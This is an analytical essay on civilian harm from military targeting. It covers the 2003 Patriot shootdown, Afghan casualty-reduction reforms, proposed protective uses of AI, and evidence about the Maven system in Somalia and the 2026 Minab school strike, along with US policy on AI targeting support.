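On 2 April 2003, a Patriot air-defence battalion was in the Karbala Gap in central Iraq to protect advancing troops from a threatened chemical attack. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had identified them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not match that report to its own tracks. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The system launched a missile that destroyed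 the jet and killed the pilot.

Lewis gives two accounts of what the operator did. In the August report, the system recommended the aircraft as a target and the operator "approved the engagement", although information was available that the aircraft was not a missile. In the March paper, the operator did not examine the track before ordering the firing units to switch to operate mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later.

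The difference affects what the case can prove about human control. If the operator approved this target, then the safeguard that many delegates in Geneva wanted was present and failed, and the natural remedies are better training and less trust in the machine. If the operator only changed the mode, nobody approved the target. The operator activated a system that then fired by itself, which is much closer to how an autonomous weapon works, although the March paper calls the Patriot's functions automated rather than autonomous. Someone who wants a person to approve every target could cite that version, because no one gave that approval.

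The accounts may be compatible. The operator gave the order after the system had misclassified the jet, so switching modes may have amounted to approval in practice. A later passage in the March paper describes the target as "pending operator approval". But an operator could switch modes without realising that a specific aircraft would be hit within seconds. Designers and investigators need to know which decision the operator thought they were making.

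On either account, there were several earlier opportunities to prevent the shootdown. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. Training did not emphasise comparing the Patriot's tracks with information from other sensors, and the unit did not discuss the engagement with higher commanders who might have known more. These failures are good evidence for Lewis's wider view of control.

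### Changes in Afghanistan from 2009

New rules in 2005, a directive in 2007 and a revision in 2008 had failed to stop serious incidents in Afghanistan. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, concluded that such deaths were undermining the mission and made protecting Afghans a priority.

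Planners began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives. For example, they positioned snipers in advance so that troops who came under fire would have less need for artillery or bombs. They also used more surveillance to learn the normal patterns of civilian activity in an area, so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. The March paper attributes much of the improvement to this shift, because it left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

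Lewis and Ilachinski describe how analysts corrected the rules as they went along. McChrystal's July 2009 directive restricted airstrikes on residential compounds, but some forces continued to bomb gatherings of people in the open, so later guidance covered those strikes too. Analysts also found that strikes begun in self-defence sometimes continued after the danger had passed. At checkpoints, some drivers took a green warning laser as a signal to go, and soldiers then fired on them for failing to stop. Commanders had banned warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but continued assessment showed that the ban led to more harm overall because it removed one of the few ways to warn a driver.

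Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and continued to fall, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. The rate of harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so a drop in the number of operations is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. When rates for several types of operation rose in January 2011, the analysts alerted headquarters, commanders made changes, and the rates fell again. The March paper adds that the available data showed no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties, and that effectiveness improved in some settings.

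This evidence is encouraging, but no comparable part of the force kept operating under the old rules as a control group, and enemy tactics and conditions were changing at the same time. The recovery in 2011 is also hard to interpret because unusually bad periods are often followed by more ordinary ones even without any intervention. "No apparent cost" is a weaker claim than no cost, especially since neither 2018 paper publishes the measurements behind it.

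Casualty records also have gaps. When troops mistake civilians for militants and nobody visits the site afterwards, they may record a successful strike. Lewis attributes half of casualties to misidentification, but this could therefore be an underestimate. If recording improved or worsened during the reforms, the trend in recorded casualties would also be misleading.

The two 2018 papers also do not independently confirm the results. The August report cites the March paper, which relies heavily on Lewis's earlier studies, and CNA was advising the force whose progress it measured. Lewis had access to operational records that most critics lacked, which makes his work valuable but hard to check.

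### Applying the lessons to AI

The argument is weakest where it applies lessons from these wars to AI. The soldiers in Kunar expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. That expectation would not have affected image-recognition software, but the software might have mistaken a sickle for a rifle because its training data contained too few sickles. It could then repeat the error at every post that used it. Extra time to think helps soldiers under stress, but it would not correct this kind of fault in the software.

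Lessons about organisation apply better to AI. A warning from software can fail to reach another unit as easily as a warning from an analyst, and operators can trust an algorithm too much, just as they can a drone. These parallels justify looking for the same weaknesses in AI systems, but an army cannot use them to predict how often those weaknesses will cause harm.

The March paper's main evidence about autonomous machines comes from self-driving cars. It cites a 2015 study in which these cars were five times as likely as conventional vehicles to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules but failed to anticipate other drivers' mistakes. Lewis concludes that weapons should do more than comply with IHL, and that diplomats should concentrate on reducing inadvertent engagements. The analogy is useful for showing that following rules does not guarantee good results,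 but it gives little indication of how large the danger is in war, where an enemy may try to deceive the machine.

He also recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which armies first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and learn from the results before moving to harder settings. This is a sensible response to the lack of evidence, because it would produce records of the systems' own mistakes. The Patriot case shows that even the easier settings can endanger friendly forces.

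### Using AI to protect civilians

In the closing chapter of the August report, Lewis proposed that AI could also reduce civilian harm. He and Ilachinski developed this idea using CNA's collection of about 2,000 incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 CNA brief, puts the total at over 2,000, identifies twelve pathways to harm, and says AI could at least partly address each of them.

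The pathways to civilian casualties fall into two groups, misidentification and collateral damage. Troops may misread a civilian's appearance or behaviour, or attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. Planners may expect and accept collateral damage, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed they had not expected it. They had overlooked people inside a building, someone had walked into the area at the last moment, or a weapon had missed its target or set off a second explosion.

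Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four functions as starting points:

- Software could watch the edges of a target area and send an alert when someone enters. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which makes newcomers harder to see.
- It could compare the images behind an estimate of collateral damage with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a house. Militaries had no standard tool for this.
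- It could warn that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one that operators were originally following.
- It could recognise a red cross or red crescent, which is difficult to see through an infrared sensor. Australian forces have tested this function in field experiments.

These tasks are well chosen because each addresses a mistake that the analysts had seen in real operations. They also limit AI to prompting people to reconsider an attack. The broader case for AI is more speculative. Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgement to fill in a matrix matching 26 steps for protecting civilians with 33 types of AI application. The matrix shows many possible uses, but these are ideas to test, and it doesn't estimate how many lives they would save.

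They also applied the ideas to an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians after intelligence suggested that their vehicle belonged to a suicide bomber. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a summary of the study, suggests that software tracking normal civilian activity might have found signs that the vehicle was involved in aid work. That is plausible, but the relevant signs are easier to pick out after an investigation has explained them. A fair trial would run the software on many recorded missions, including ones with real attackers, and count both the civilians it detected and its false alarms, since operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

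An alert must also reach someone who can stop the attack. In Uruzgan, people had already spotted the children, but the information did not reach the commander. CNA (2024) lists four general types of failure behind civilian harm: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, biased assumptions, and a failure to explore ways of reducing harm. Better detection mostly helps with understanding the civilian environment.

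Money and priorities may be a larger obstacle to protecting civilians than technology. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that militaries bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and that less harm to civilians was a side benefit. In 2022 they did not see armed forces around the world seeking equipment for the purpose of reducing civilian harm.

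## Evidence from AI used in targeting since the report

Lewis pointed out in 2018 that AI targeting support was more readily available than autonomous weapons but received less attention from policymakers. Since then, the American strikes that raise the most serious questions about AI have involved software that suggests targets to people, who decide whether to fire.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

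Project Maven began as a way to scan drone video and now supports much of the targeting process. It arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. After Google left the project, the American software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on a single display, and computer-vision models search the images for people, vehicles and other objects.

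The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. In 2024 the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets of one night's strikes. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* calls this probably the first public American statement about AI in individual strikes.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published that year showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Numbers like these have been missing from the ethical debate over whether machines endanger civilians less than soldiers do. But they measure how accurately objects are recognized, not how many people are killed. Software that overlooks a tank, for example, has made an error without harming any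 civilian.

The United States used Maven far more heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day.

Maven by then reportedly included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, saying that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used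 the software to select targets.

### Maven in Somalia

Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's main figures. The last row of the table was calculated by dividing those figures.

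| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to just over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

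The study does not separate Maven's effect from that of looser rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

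The comparison is harder to interpret because the "before" period includes about nine months under the new rules. Comparing strikes from those nine months with strikes from 2018 would be more informative, since the rules were similar but only the later strikes could have used Maven. Even then, an analyst would need to know which strikes had used it. Bot Mutiny reports that the study itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

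Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to claims that it did, but the looser rules might have hidden a modest benefit in these data. Shabibi also notes that more strikes would be consistent with Maven's goals, which include finding more targets and attacking them faster, so deaths might not have fallen even if each strike had become safer.

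Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The published account contains no Pentagon response. In 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). The official record is therefore not useful for checking Airwars' figures.

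Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's part is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

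If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which people then wrongly treated as a threat. That detection exposed the men to attack, and better object recognition would not have saved them. Lewis's safeguards barely address the danger of detecting more things than a force has time to understand.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) also counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some early reports said 175.

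The error began with an old record in the American target database, which listed the school building as a military facility. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images had since shown a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarises reporting by CNN.

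An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

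As the war approached, people in the military reportedly warned that target information was out of date. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. The warnings appear to have concerned the quality of the intelligence in general, and they do not show that a commander knew the building was a school.

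EconoTimes also summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to propose targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

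Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

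A person then apparently approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. Cooper described general practice and Petraeus gave his own assessment, so neither statement shows what the approving officer saw or how long the officer had to consider it.

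### Disputes about Minab

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had concluded the missile was American. According to Airwars, the official position is more guarded, stating that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. President Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence.

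Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the strike was aimed at the school building, and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from an attack on the base. In Lewis's terms, the Minab strike was therefore a misidentification.

The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the US had acted recklessly (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and its finding that a state acted recklessly does not identify a guilty person.

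AI's role is the hardest question to settle. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people and that early speculation about AI had been wrong. Bloomberg's later account included overreliance on AI among several causes. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and others may have trusted it because it came from Maven.

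The strike might have happened without Maven. Staff had already reviewed the building several times at a slower pace and left the record unchanged, so more time might not have helped. American forces had also made terrible mistakes before Maven was in wide use. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. The best-supported conclusion is that AI did not introduce the error but may have removed a chance to catch it. The Pentagon could let others test this by publishing its inquiry, including how long staff spent on the target and what was on their screens.

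### Would Lewis's safeguards have helped?

Some of the reported failures match safeguards that Lewis had proposed eight years earlier, but others fall outside his table.

| Reported failure | Closest safeguard in Lewis's table | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Correct bias in training data | Poorly: the fault was in operational records, not training data |
| The 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | Provide a substitute for the missing human override, using data from several systems | Partly: Lewis meant this for systems with no operator watching |
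| Commanders bypassed warnings | None | The table assumes commanders who want to reduce the risk |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Build trust that matches the system, the setting and the purpose | Closely |
| Maven produced targets in minutes while vetting remained optional | Write a policy on other uses of AI in operations | Closely, if the policy makes vetting compulsory |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | None | The table does not require such specialists |

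Lewis worried that a model trained on poor examples would fail to recognise what it saw, but at Minab, a model that recognised every object correctly could still have recommended the school as a target if it relied on a database that listed the building as a military facility. Connecting the databases would have been an ordinary improvement in record-keeping, useful with or without AI.

Minab supports Lewis's wider argument more than it supports his checklist. The information that could have saved the school existed, as it had at Uruzgan, but did not reach the people choosing the target. If a person already approves every strike, as Central Command says, a rule requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome. But the case also suggests that a military may not keep procedures it has learned to value, since the United States built an office for this kind of work and then cut it.

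### The decline of assessment

In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which built on work under three predecessors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence became the Pentagon's central office for work on civilian harm. The center provided a permanent staff for assessment as Lewis understood it, and that staff could carry lessons from one war to the next.

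The centre's staff reportedly fell from 40 to nine under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Air Force Times puts the cut at about 90%, which would leave even fewer, and reports that Central Command's own civilian-casualty team shrank from ten people to one. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the cuts affected how strikes were planned as well as how they were studied afterwards, because the specialists might otherwise have examined the school before the attack.

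The Pentagon still publishes some casualty figures. In its latest report to Congress, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026), but claimed that American attacks on boats had killed none. Government officials told Turse that the report was "sickening" and a "joke" (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). Africa Command has stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm (*US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*).

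Publishing a total is also a much smaller task than the assessment Lewis had in mind. A study of Maven modelled on the Afghan ones would need to record, for every strike, what the software recommended, what staff checked and what investigators later found. It could then show whether Maven's targets were wrong more often than those chosen by human analysts, which the Somalia figures and the Minab leaks cannot show.

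In response to Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. This resembles the protective uses that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed. It would have had a good chance of working at Minab because the school, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

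Such a check helps only if it uses information that the target database lacks. The reports of bypassed warnings also suggest that commanders in a hurry might not act on the doubts it raised.

### Rules for AI targeting support

Policy still treats autonomous weapons more strictly than software that helps people choose targets. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Maven does not trigger that review because it does not fire weapons, however much its recommendations influence the person who does. Bot Mutiny reports that the definition under discussion at the Geneva talks covers a system that both selects and strikes a target, which would also leave out Maven.

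In 2026 the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System, on which the military depends, would become a "program of record", which secures its place in the military's long-term plans and budgets. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when it argues publicly for the technology, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Members of Congress have mostly asked for information. Common Dreams reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs, asked Hegseth in a letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In October Representative Jason Crow asked when the Pentagon would publish its inquiry. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster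 than people could authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Foreign Policy In Focus has proposed that Congress go further and adopt a "civilian stop rule", under which an AI system would be temporarily suspended from comparable missions if there was credible evidence of grave civilian harm involving it. The military would have a reason to investigate quickly, because it would want the system back. The rule would also cover targeting support, which Directive 3000.09's senior review does not. But Congress could enforce it only if the Pentagon disclosed which strikes had used AI and kept enough investigators to find out what had gone wrong.
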